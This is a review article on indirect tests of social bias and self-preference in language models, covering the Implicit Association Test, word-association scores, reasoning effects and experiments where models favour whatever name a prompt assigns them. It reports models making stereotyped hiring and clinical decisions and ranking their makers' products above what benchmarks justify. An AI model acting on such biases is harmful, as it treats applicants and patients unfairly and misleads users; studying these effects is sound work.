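# Evidence for implicit social cognition and metacognition in language models

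## What the experiments claim to find, and the terms they use

Psychologists say people show implicit social cognition when they act on attitudes they have not stated, and metacognition when they keep track of their own thinking. Researchers now test language models for both. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to divide lists of words between pairs of social groups. Its answers averaged 0.589 on a scale from 0 (no stereotyped pattern) to 1 (every word followed the stereotype). When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the average fell to 0.181.

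The experiments fall into three groups. Studies of social associations look for attitudes and stereotypes that a model would not state if asked directly, and check whether the model views itself favourably. In one such experiment, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, rated Vladimir Putin differently after writing an essay about him. Studies of preferences offer a model many pairs of outcomes or tasks and check whether its choices form a consistent ranking. Studies of self-monitoring check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it can predict its own behaviour, and whether it can report what is happening inside it.

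A positive result can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the model's responses resemble a person's. A stronger claim is that something inside the model plays the role that an attitude, a preference or a monitoring process plays in a person. Neither claim implies that the model experiences anything.

### Implicit social cognition

The term "implicit social cognition" and its original definition come from Greenwald and Banaji (1995). They define an implicit attitude as an "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified)" trace of past experience that affects how favourably a person feels, thinks or acts towards a social object, such as a person, place or policy. They define implicit stereotypes and implicit self-esteem similarly.

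Greenwald and Banaji took the idea from research on memory. People who have glanced at a list of words later tend to complete word fragments with words from that list, even when they can barely recall or recognise it. Judgments about one's own life can show a similar influence. In one study that Greenwald and Banaji review, people who took a telephone survey on a sunny day rated their quality of life higher than people who took it on a rainy day. The difference vanished when the interviewer began by asking about the weather. When an effect shrinks or disappears once people notice its source, Greenwald and Banaji treat that as important evidence that the effect is implicit.

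Researchers need indirect measures to study such effects. A researcher using a direct measure asks people what they think of something and takes the answer as the measurement, while one using an indirect measure infers the attitude from responses to some other task. Greenwald and Banaji went through the 1989 issues of four social psychology journals and found 47 studies that measured attitudes. All 47 used a direct measure, and only six also used an indirect one.

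The meaning of "implicit" has since weakened. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, define it as "indirectly measured", which leaves open whether the person is aware of the attitude. This weaker sense suits language models better because we can use it without settling what awareness would be in a model. For a model, then, implicit social cognition means attitudes, stereotypes and self-evaluations that influence its responses but that it does not state or deliberately report.

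### The Implicit Association Test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the best-known indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. A participant at a computer sorts words as quickly as possible by pressing a left or right key. In a typical version, the participant first sorts flower names to the left and insect names to the right, then pleasant words to the left and unpleasant words to the right. The participant then does both tasks at once, so that flowers share a key with pleasant words. After some practice with flowers and insects on swapped sides, the participant repeats the combined task with insects sharing a key with pleasant words.

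Most people find the last step harder and slow down. The test score is the difference in average reaction time between the two combined tasks, and researchers take it to measure how much more strongly a person associates pleasantness with flowers than with insects. Among 32 students, the average difference was about 167 milliseconds. Greenwald and colleagues then replaced flowers and insects with first names typical of Black and White Americans. White students who described themselves as unprejudiced still tended to respond faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words.

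Psychologists still disagree about what these reaction times measure. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* reviews evidence that people can predict their scores with considerable accuracy and that some can fake them. The accurate predictions are evidence against the view that the test reveals attitudes people cannot see in themselves. Greenwald and Lai pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.50 between the same people's scores on two occasions, which is low for a measure of a lasting trait. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no evidence that the test measures anything distinct from what people will report when asked.

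The largest recent test of whether such scores predict behaviour was an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposing views design and run together. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) covered 2,114 White Americans and several laboratory measures of discrimination. Self-reported attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures explained about another 2.5%. The collaborators accept that these figures could support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading.

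Two indirect tests built on the same task can also correlate for reasons unrelated to prejudice. *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on Schimmack's own blog, Replication Index, compares two versions of the IAT to two thermometers left in the sun, which agree partly because the sun distorts both readings. The same caution applies when researchers run several variants of one prompt on a language model and treat agreement between the results as confirmation.

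Apsel and Jones describe a view, which has become more prominent, that the IAT reflects statistical regularities in a person's surroundings, so groups and traits that often occur together come to mind together, whatever the person believes. As support, they note that simple programs that represent a word by the words that appear near it in ordinary text reproduce many human IAT results. This view applies fairly easily to language models, because they also learn from text. A model's stereotyped score may show only that the stereotype was common in its training text.

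Researchers do not score models on reaction times, so they need a substitute. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) sort the substitutes into word association, text the model writes on request (such as a reference letter), and decisions such as whom to pick for a job. In a word association test, such as the one Apsel and Jones gave to Claude Opus 4.1, the model assigns each word on a list to one of two names or groups.

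### Metacognition and introspection

Metacognition concerns one's own mind, unlike theory of mind, which is the ability to reason about other people's beliefs. The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularized the term metacognition in the 1970s. Most later work follows the structure that Nelson and Narens (1990) set out in *Metamemory*. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down.

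A student preparing for an exam judges how well she knows each item (monitoring) and moves on when she thinks she knows it well enough (control). Her monitoring may be inaccurate and still affect what she does. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item until they were sure they would get it right, but later recalled only 49% of the items. For this reason, Nelson and Narens treat what people say about their own minds as data to be explained, and look for distortions in it without assuming that it is accurate.

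Work on language models uses the word "metacognition" more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Many papers apply the term to a model that merely looks over its answer and revises it. Strictly, metacognition requires a model to monitor its own states or performance and use the result to control what it does. Liu and colleagues found conflicting results on whether models meet even the looser standards.

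Introspection is a narrower term that means reporting one's own internal states based on those states rather than on inference from outside evidence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for it, but it is debatable whether both are necessary and whether together they are sufficient.

A self-report shows privileged access if it depends on internal states and could not have come from the input alone. If someone says at one o'clock that they are hungry, they may well be right, but a colleague could have guessed it from the time. They use information the colleague lacks when they report a toothache that nothing in their behaviour or circumstances reveals.

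Second-order computation is processing that represents something about another internal state, rather than only using that state. For example, tiredness makes a driver brake late. If the driver thinks "I am too tired to judge distances" and pulls over, the driver is also representing the tiredness.

### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The context window is everything the model processes at a given step, including text from the user, the developer and the model's own earlier output. A conversation usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer that often include the model's name. A model that correctly gives its own name may therefore only be repeating the system prompt.

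Each layer of a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which are what researchers usually mean by a model's internal states. To find out what information the activations carry, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property from them. For example, the researcher can collect activations while the model processes sentences that describe either wrongdoing or innocent acts, then fit the probe to tell the two apart. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test for use by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations, such as one associated with a particular concept, and observing whether the output changes.

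These terms make the two conditions on introspection, privileged access and second-order computation, more exact. A model's self-report fails the test of privileged access if a classifier that sees only the context window could have produced it. Second-order computation is harder to establish, because every computation in a model uses activations. As Singh and colleagues observe, a model reads its own activations when it labels a film review as positive, yet nobody considers this introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect tampering very reliably without monitoring the state as such.

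Developers first train a model to predict huge quantities of text. They then use example answers and ratings of its output to train it to be helpful, avoid offensive statements and speak in a certain manner. This later stage also affects a chatbot's statements about itself, so a statement that it has or lacks preferences may reflect what developers rewarded. The same training keeps many models from producing openly stereotyped statements, which is a large part of why researchers turned to indirect tests.

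### Effect sizes and repeated queries

Many of these studies report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. In the 1998 flower and insect test, the average difference in reaction time was 166.8 milliseconds and the standard deviation was 140.2, so d was 1.19. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

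Those labels come from research on people, and they mislead when the respondent is a model. Suppose two groups of people rate a politician on a nine-point scale after reading different articles. The averages are 6 and 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so d is 0.5. Then a model answers the same question 20 times after each article. After one article it answers 6 19 times and 7 once, and after the other it answers 5 19 times and 6 once. The averages again differ by one point, but the standard deviation is only about 0.22, so d is roughly 4.5. If all the answers after each article were identical, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be undefined.

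The ninefold increase comes entirely from the smaller standard deviation. Among people, the standard deviation mostly reflects how much they differ from one another, while across a model's repeated answers to one fixed question it reflects the random draw of words, which a researcher can narrow or widen with a setting called temperature. The difference in points on the scale is therefore a fairer comparison than d, since a d of 4.5 from a model does not mean that the article shifted the model's answers nine times as far as it shifted people's.

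Repeated queries cause a related problem for tests of statistical significance. Fifty people differ in their upbringings and opinions, so a result that holds across them probably holds for others like them. Fifty queries to one model are more like asking one person the same question fifty times and erasing their memory after each answer. Adding queries gives a more precise estimate of that model's average answer to that prompt, so even a trivial difference will eventually count as significant. The extra queries provide no information about other models, and little about other wordings unless the researcher varies the wording.

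Apsel and Jones ran each stereotype test 50 times per model and condition, reshuffling the words on every run, and compared runs with and without reasoning. When they pooled the models, the test for each stereotype had 398 degrees of freedom, the number appropriate for 400 independent observations. But the runs came from only four families of models, so as evidence about language models in general, the sample is closer to four than to 400. Across all stereotypes, reasoning lowered the average score by 0.189, a highly significant result, but the size of the fall varied widely between families. It was 0.408 for Claude and 0.283 for OpenAI's models, compared with 0.028 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.001 for Meta's Llama 3.3.

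## Word-association tests of social bias

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the word association test that Apsel and Jones gave to Claude Opus 4.1. They wanted a counterpart to the IAT that would work on commercial chatbots, whose activations outsiders usually cannot inspect. Researchers have since used the test to measure associations with other social groups and with the names of language models.

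### How the test works

To test for a stereotype about gender and careers, a researcher chooses a name for each gender, such as Ben and Julia, and two equal-sized sets of words, one about careers (salary, office, management) and one about family (home, wedding, relatives). The researcher shuffles the words into a single list and gives it to the model with the instruction "For each word pick a word — Julia or Ben", asking it to write its choice after each word and add no other text. The prompt does not mention gender or stereotypes.

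The score is the share of career words that went to Ben, plus the share of family words that went to Julia, minus 1. Suppose a model gives 9 of 10 career words to Ben and 8 of 10 family words to Julia. Its score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, and a perfect reversal scores −1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.71 here, but the paper's own worked example uses shares of each category, as do Apsel and Jones.)

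A model that chose names at random would average 0, because it would pair half the words in each category with the stereotyped name. A model that wrote "Ben" after every word would also score 0, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The score therefore measures stereotyped pairing and is not affected by a general preference for one name.

### Results on models of 2023 and 2024

Bai and colleagues ran their main tests between March and May 2024 on eight models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca-7B, a small model built on Llama. They took 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health from earlier research on people. They tested each model on each stereotype 50 times with each of four versions of the prompt.

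With the basic wording, the average score across all models and stereotypes was 0.243. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.412 and GPT-4 averaged 0.390, while the smallest Llama model averaged only 0.028. The most extreme results came from words for race and skin colour. When GPT-4 had to label words "black" or "white", it typically labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", averaging 0.998 over 50 runs. Across the eight models, the average was 0.781 for associating dark skin with unpleasant words, 0.631 for associating disability with unpleasant words, and 0.357 for associating women with family. The average for sexual orientation was −0.117, which means the models gave slightly more of the pleasant words to gay people.

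Surnames typical of Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans produced averages close to zero, although individual runs scored far from zero. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.057 for Hispanic surnames, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.219 to 0.333. For 50 runs, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 1, which is possible only if nearly every run scored close to +1 or −1. In almost every run, the model gave all the pleasant words to one surname and all the unpleasant words to the other, but which surname got the pleasant words varied from run to run.

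Wording also mattered more for some groups than for others. GPT-4 scored −1 for Arab and Muslim names with the basic wording, a perfect reversal of the stereotype, and 0.214 and 0.116 with two rewordings of the same instruction. Its score for "black" and "white" stayed above 0.97 with all three wordings.

Models showed much less bias when answering direct questions. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions that the available information could not settle, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, had not worked hard enough to keep their job. In 98% of cases, it answered that there was not enough information. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same contrast for seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in English and Spanish they mostly paired positive words with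 "cisgender" and negative words with "transgender".

### When models reason before answering

In a February 2026 study, Apsel and Jones repeated the test on the fifteen stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original work. Average bias fell sharply for Claude and OpenAI's models, but it fell much more on some stereotypes than on others.

| Stereotype | Claude Opus 4.1, without → with reasoning | GPT-4.1 → o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without → with reasoning |
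|---|---|---|---|
| Men and careers, women and family | 0.995 → 0.028 | 0.989 → 0.225 | 0.813 → 0.691 |
| Black people and guilt | 0.978 → 0.160 | 0.998 → 0.094 | 0.998 → 0.998 |
| Men and power | 0.703 → −0.247 | 0.576 → 0.027 | 0.688 → 0.676 |
| "Black" and unpleasant words | 0.998 → 0.658 | 0.998 → 0.234 | 0.888 → 0.998 |
| Disability and unpleasant words | 0.937 → 0.528 | 0.997 → 0.348 | 0.997 → 0.997 |
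| Old age and unpleasant words | 0.904 → 0.887 | 0.467 → 0.752 | 0.868 → 0.104 |
| Dark skin and unpleasant words | 0.998 → 0.998 | 0.998 → 0.973 | 0.978 → 0.998 |

With reasoning, Claude's gender and career score fell almost to zero, but its skin colour score did not change. Apsel and Jones suggest that "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people, so a model can pair "dark" with "tragic" without treating the answer as a stereotype. The age results are harder to explain. With reasoning, Claude's score barely changed, OpenAI's models scored higher, and Gemini's association mostly disappeared.

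Of the four comparisons, only those for Claude and Gemini isolate reasoning well, because each has a setting that turns reasoning on or off in the same model. The OpenAI comparison is between two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, whose training may differ in other ways. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to the prompt, but they kept the instruction to write no additional text. Llama therefore had little opportunity to reason in writing, which may be why its average hardly changed.

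A further experiment tested whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near words for bad things, such as damage and illness, and "restore" near words for good ones, such as peace and health. The models had to match neutral words like these with clearly pleasant or unpleasant words, such as "joy" and "greed". Without reasoning, they tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, as ordinary language does. Reasoning did not significantly change this in any of the four model families.

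Apsel and Jones therefore suspect that reasoning brings in values that developers trained into the models. Developers train models to avoid racial stereotypes but have no reason to train them against linking "cause" with "greed". The scores alone cannot show whether these values shape the answer from the start or the model forms a stereotyped answer and then suppresses it.

Models can also use reasoning to justify stereotypes. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted the word association test to medicine and ran it on ten models in mid-2025. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 0.32 on the test, compared with 0.47 for the standard DeepSeek-Chat. The researchers often found plausible medical justifications for biased choices in the reasoning, such as a claim that a group of patients had historically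 been less compliant.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

The word association test needs a named group and a known stereotype. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general tendency, long studied by psychologists in people, to favour one's own group and think badly of others. They collected 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" from each of 77 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

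Of the 56 models that completed the bare phrase, 52 were more positive after "We are" and 50 were more negative after "They are". Overall, "We are" sentences had 93% higher odds of being positive, and "They are" sentences had 115% higher odds of being negative. These are changes in odds, so the changes in percentage points are smaller. For example, if 40% of "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 56% of "We are" sentences were.

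Hu and colleagues found the same biases in human writing. In four large collections of web text of the kind used to train models, the odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 70% higher after "They are". Many chatbots cannot simply continue a phrase, so the researchers gave them a longer prompt with some web text as context. Models further trained on human preferences tended to show less of both biases, though the longer prompt may account for part of the difference.

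Hu and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 and two other families of models on social media posts by American Democrats and Republicans. After this training, the increase in odds that a "We are" sentence was positive went from 86% to 361%, and the increase in odds that a "They are" sentence was negative went from 83% to 550%. When they retrained a small GPT-2 model on the same posts without the positive sentences about "us" and the negative sentences about "them", both biases returned to roughly their original levels or lower.

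This experiment is stronger evidence about causes than any of the word association scores because it tested the effect of changing the training text. It also counts against describing the bias as loyalty to a group. The same GPT-2 model wrote "We are" sentences in a Democratic or a Republican voice, depending on the posts it had just been trained on, and "we" referred to the speaker in the text it was imitating.

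### From associations to decisions

People who use a language model to screen job applicants care more about its recommendations than its word pairings, so Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task to match each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Ben and Julia, a married couple, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. A score of 1 means every decision disadvantages the marginalised group, and 0.5 means no overall tendency. The eight models averaged 0.647.

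The two kinds of score can match poorly for a given stereotype. The averages below come from the supplement to Bai and colleagues' paper.

| Stereotype | Word association (0 = no bias) | Decision (0.5 = no bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | 0.781 | 0.539 |
| "Black" and "white" | 0.705 | 0.635 |
| Gender and careers | 0.357 | 0.744 |
| Black Americans (surnames; hiring) | −0.027 | 0.722 |
| Asian Americans (surnames; hiring) | −0.030 | 0.783 |

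An auditor relying on the word test would have worried most about skin colour and least about hiring, although the hiring decisions were far more biased. The two hiring rows do not match exactly, because the word test used pleasant and unpleasant words while the decision involved high-status and low-status jobs. They still show that a score near zero on the word test does not guarantee fair treatment.

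Bai and colleagues also found a link between association scores and decisions within individual answers from GPT-4. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. In the fitted model, the probability of such a decision rises from about 61% at a score of 0 to about 81% at a score of 1. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its decisions may simply have stayed consistent with the word pairings it had just written. The decisions also reused the groups and words of the association test. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues call the correlation mainly "a sanity check" and leave open how well the scores would predict other decisions.

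GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it had to choose which of two people got which role. The two-person format forced it to treat them differently. With yes-or-no questions, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time.

The clinical study by Jia and colleagues found the same mismatch between associations and decisions. The models assigned words such as "compliant" to white patients and "non-compliant" to Black patients, and GPT-4o scored 0.997 on this test. About 66% of all valid decisions followed the stereotype. The average association was much stronger for socioeconomic status (0.56) than for religion (0.18), but fewer decisions followed the stereotype for socioeconomic status (about 56%) than for religion (about 70%). On health insurance, GPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype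 even though the association was at its maximum.

The abstract of the clinical study reports that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the published odds ratios are below 1 in all six categories, which indicates the opposite. For gender the ratio is 0.055, so a one-point rise in the association score went with about 94% lower odds of a discriminatory decision. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong stereotypes trigger safety training while weak ones do not. Reverse-coding one of the variables would produce the same pattern. Until someone establishes which explanation is right, the study is poor evidence that associations carry over to clinical decisions, although it does show that the decisions were often biased.

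Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can acquire new social biases while making decisions, so some biases may not begin as associations. A test built from familiar human stereotypes would miss these new biases.

### What "implicit" can mean without reaction times

The IAT has a correct key for every word, so only the participant's speed reveals an association. The word association test has no correct answers and measures associations from the answers themselves. A person who wrote "black" next to "nasty" on a paper form would have made the association openly. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their task "depends on explicit word associations" and warn against comparing its scores with human IAT scores. Like Greenwald and Lai, they use "implicit" only to mean that the measurement is indirect,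 and so make no claim about whether a model is conscious.

Two other measures come closer to measuring association strength. One is the probability that the model gives each possible answer before the program draws a word. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 consistently gave higher probabilities to stereotyped pairings, so the scores did not come from a few lucky draws. But this does not independently confirm the scores, because the same probabilities generate the answers that the test counts.

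The other measure uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Words with similar uses have similar embeddings. Lin and Li explain that the similarity between two words can take the place of a fast reaction time. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, since they had no access to GPT-4's own. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged the results for each stereotype. For Llama 3 8B, whose activations are public, the correlation after averaging reached 0.73 in a middle layer but was a non-significant 0.30 in the last.

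These correlations modestly support the claim that something inside a model plays the role that an association plays in a person. Like a successful probe, they show that related information is present, but only a test such as steering could show that the model uses that information to pair the words.

There is evidence that a model can recognise its own "implicit" bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a follow-up to the word association test in which ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings. Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4 largely failed to detect bias when it moderated its own answers. But that check looked for categories such as hate, harassment and violence, which don't cover a list that pairs "wedding" with "Julia", so GPT-4 could recognise the stereotype and still pass the list.

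Bias can still be implicit in the weaker sense that a model's answers follow a stereotype it does not endorse when asked directly. A prompt that offers "black" and "white" as labels fits this sense less well than some other versions of the test, because it makes the subject fairly obvious. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) describes a less obvious design, in which the model assigns adjectives to Writer A or Writer B, one of whom writes in dialect.

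### Why models pair the words as they do

The simplest explanation is that models reproduce the statistics of their training text. The partisan retraining by Hu and colleagues supports this directly, and so does the finding that models treat neutral words like "cause" in the same way. But word statistics alone do not explain why reasoning changed the social associations but not the others. They are also hard to reconcile with scores of 0.998, because associations in text are a matter of degree, and a model that sampled each pairing in proportion to them should produce some mixed lists.

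Bai and colleagues favour an explanation that resembles human prejudice, in which safety training suppresses openly biased statements but leaves the underlying disposition in place. This accounts for models showing less bias when asked directly than when pairing words. The GPT-4o result also supports it, since Bai and colleagues saw very little improvement on their test even though OpenAI had described extensive testing for bias before release. However, a disposition should show up across different tasks, and the association scores did not predict well which decisions would be biased. The biased hiring decisions are themselves evidence of a disposition, but they do not show that the word test measures it.

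A third possibility is that the models interpret the instruction as a request to sort the list into two groups using the conventional pairing. This is a reasonable reading, because the prompt requires a name for every word, offers no "neither" option and forbids comment. The surname results fit this explanation well, because Claude 3 Opus kept separating pleasant words from unpleasant ones even when it did not consistently match the same surname to each group. Each answer also joins the context window, so the first few pairings can set the pattern for the rest of the list, which would turn a slight initial preference into a score near 1. Bai and colleagues also found that changing the instructions affected the results, as a system prompt telling GPT-4 to treat all groups equally cut its average score from 0.40 to 0.24.

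Ambiguity can explain why a model sorts the words so neatly, but the model must still have learned the stereotype to know which group conventionally gets the unpleasant ones. An expectation about word puzzles also doesn't easily explain why models recommended applicants from ethnic minorities for lower-status jobs.

The most plausible explanation is that models learn the direction of the pairings from word statistics in their training text, and that the instruction exaggerates the strength of these pairings by forcing a choice. Researchers could test this by adding a "neither" option. If the explanation is right, most scores near 1 should fall sharply, but models should still give the stereotyped name a higher probability than the other name. If models kept choosing the stereotyped name when they could decline, the case for a lasting disposition would be much stronger.

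## Whether models favour whatever they are told they are

Researchers can also give a model a word association test in which it pairs good and bad words with the names of language models, including its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 related experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models. The models mostly paired the good words with whichever name the system prompt assigned them. Lehr and colleagues call this "self-love" and argue that neither priming nor role-play explains it. They have strong evidence for the behaviour but much weaker evidence for this interpretation.

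### Websites and developer interfaces

In their first experiments, Lehr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 through the models' public websites. Each model had to match eight good words (such as "love" and "smart") and eight bad words (such as "war" and "dumb") with one of two model names, its own or a rival's. The score was the percentage of words matched in the model's own favour, with good words going to itself and bad words to the rival. Random answers would average 50%. Over 80 queries for each matchup, the averages ranged from 87% (Gemini against Claude) to 98% (GPT-4o against Gemini).

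These averages leave out a few answers that Lehr and colleagues treated as refusals. Claude sometimes assigned every word, good and bad, to itself, and its stated reason was to avoid attaching bad words to a competitor. Counting those answers lowers Claude's average from 97% to 93% against GPT, and from 93% to 86% against Gemini.

The preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues then repeated the GPT-4o test through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which developers use to send queries from their own programs. Across 240 queries per rival, GPT-4o favoured its own name in 51% of pairings against Claude and 53% against Gemini, neither significantly different from chance.

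The ChatGPT website's system prompt begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", but a query through the API has no such line unless the developer adds one. Without that line, GPT-4o often misidentified itself. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0 through the API, but on the website it corrected them and said it was ChatGPT.

Nearly all the individual answers were one-sided, although they averaged 51%. GPT-4o favoured itself in 120 of the 240 answers and Claude in 118, with two ties. The standard deviation was 46 percentage points, so most answers split good and bad words almost completely between the two names, as Claude 3 Opus did with Hispanic surnames. GPT-4o separated good words from bad sharply with or without the system prompt, and the prompt determined which name got the good words.

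### Giving a model its own name or a rival's

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not reliably identify themselves by name through the API, so Lehr and colleagues could assign them names. They added one line to the system prompt, giving either the model's real name or a rival's. They also told both models that they were Kingo, an invented model from a fictional company called Ramp AI. In January 2026 they repeated the main test on four models with downloadable weights. The table shows the percentage of pairings that favoured the model's real name.

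| Model tested (rival) | Prompt gives real name | Prompt gives rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Gemini) | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o (Claude) | 91.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o (Kingo) | 92.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (GPT) | 98.9 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Claude) | 89.5 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Kingo) | 91.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Qwen) | 64.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (Llama) | 99.1 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (Mistral) | 95.8 | 60.6 |
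| Mistral Large 3 (DeepSeek) | 91.3 | 39.3 |

The assigned name made a large difference in every row, though the preference did not always reverse. DeepSeek still leaned towards its own name when the prompt said it was Mistral. (GPT-4o's answers under a false name varied so little that Cohen's d reached −37.5 against Gemini.)

The Kingo result is the most informative because Kingo does not exist, so the product's reputation cannot explain why GPT-4o gave it almost all the good words. The effect also held across three rewordings of the instructions and with a different word list that used terms such as "accurate" and "unreliable".

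All the models in the table answered without reasoning first. Lehr and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because newer reasoning models could usually name their own family. o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so correctly in 314 of 320 trials through the API with no system prompt. It is therefore unclear whether a model that can identify itself would still favour a different identity when a prompt assigns it one. Reasoning might also weaken the effect, as it weakened many of the stereotypes that Apsel and Jones tested.

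The Association for Psychological Science profile *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes the paper as submitted for publication and lists a conference poster from February 2026. No independent group appears to have repeated the name-and-word test on these models or later ones.

### Companies, chief executives and advice

The preference extended to the companies that make the models. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of pairings when the prompt said it was ChatGPT, but in 10% when the prompt said it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google over Anthropic in 74% of pairings when told it was Gemini and in 13% when told it was Claude.

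The results for chief executives were much weaker, although the paper's abstract groups them with the rest. Under its own name, GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman, favouring Altman in only 38% of pairings. That fell to 9% when the model was given a false identity. Gemini favoured Pichai over Altman in about 95% of pairings under either name. Lehr and colleagues suggest that Pichai's public standing anchored the answers.

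Word pairings can be a poor guide to decisions, as the hiring results in the previous section showed, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice. In one scenario, an executive is considering a job candidate who thinks one model will revolutionise life on Earth and a rival model is overrated. In two others, a software firm is considering a security tool and a hospital is considering a medical chatbot, each built on one model and promoted as better than its rival. The models rated one version of a scenario at a time on seven-point scales.

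The models rated the option that matched their assigned name significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its comparisons. Gemini did so in all six comparisons where the prompt gave it a rival's name, but in only two of the six where the prompt gave it its own. When given its own name, Gemini rated a medical chatbot built on Claude as slightly safer than one built on Gemini.

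The differences were small. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the candidate who praised GPT an average rating of 5.17 and the candidate who praised Gemini 4.98. The largest gap in any comparison was 0.55 points. Lehr and colleagues also calculated that a randomly chosen rating of the self-aligned option would beat a randomly chosen rating of the alternative 65.6% of the time. The effect looks larger by this measure because the ratings varied so little. A gap of 0.2 points could decide between two nearly identical candidates, but it would not lift a weak candidate above a strong one.

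Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, found a similarly modest bias when they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias. Ranking products is closer to what a customer would ask a model to do. But a model may have seen more favourable material about its maker's products in training, which could produce the same rankings without any preference for itself.

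### Priming

Seeing a name can bring to mind whatever a person associates with it, an effect psychologists call priming. The line "You are ChatGPT" might work this way, because the name already has good associations. To test this, Lehr and colleagues told the models which model they were not. If mentioning the name is enough, "You are not ChatGPT" should also make a model favour GPT.

GPT-4o favoured GPT in 94% of pairings after being told "You are ChatGPT", but in only 42% to 50% after three versions of a statement denying that it was ChatGPT. Simple priming therefore cannot explain the main result.

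The rest of the negation evidence is mixed. If identity drives the preference, telling a model that it is not the rival should favour its own name more than telling it that it is not itself. The two models followed this pattern under two of the three wordings, though the difference for Gemini was significant under only one. Those two wordings also told the model that it was a different prominent or major model. In a task that offers only two names, this comes close to telling the model that it is the other one.

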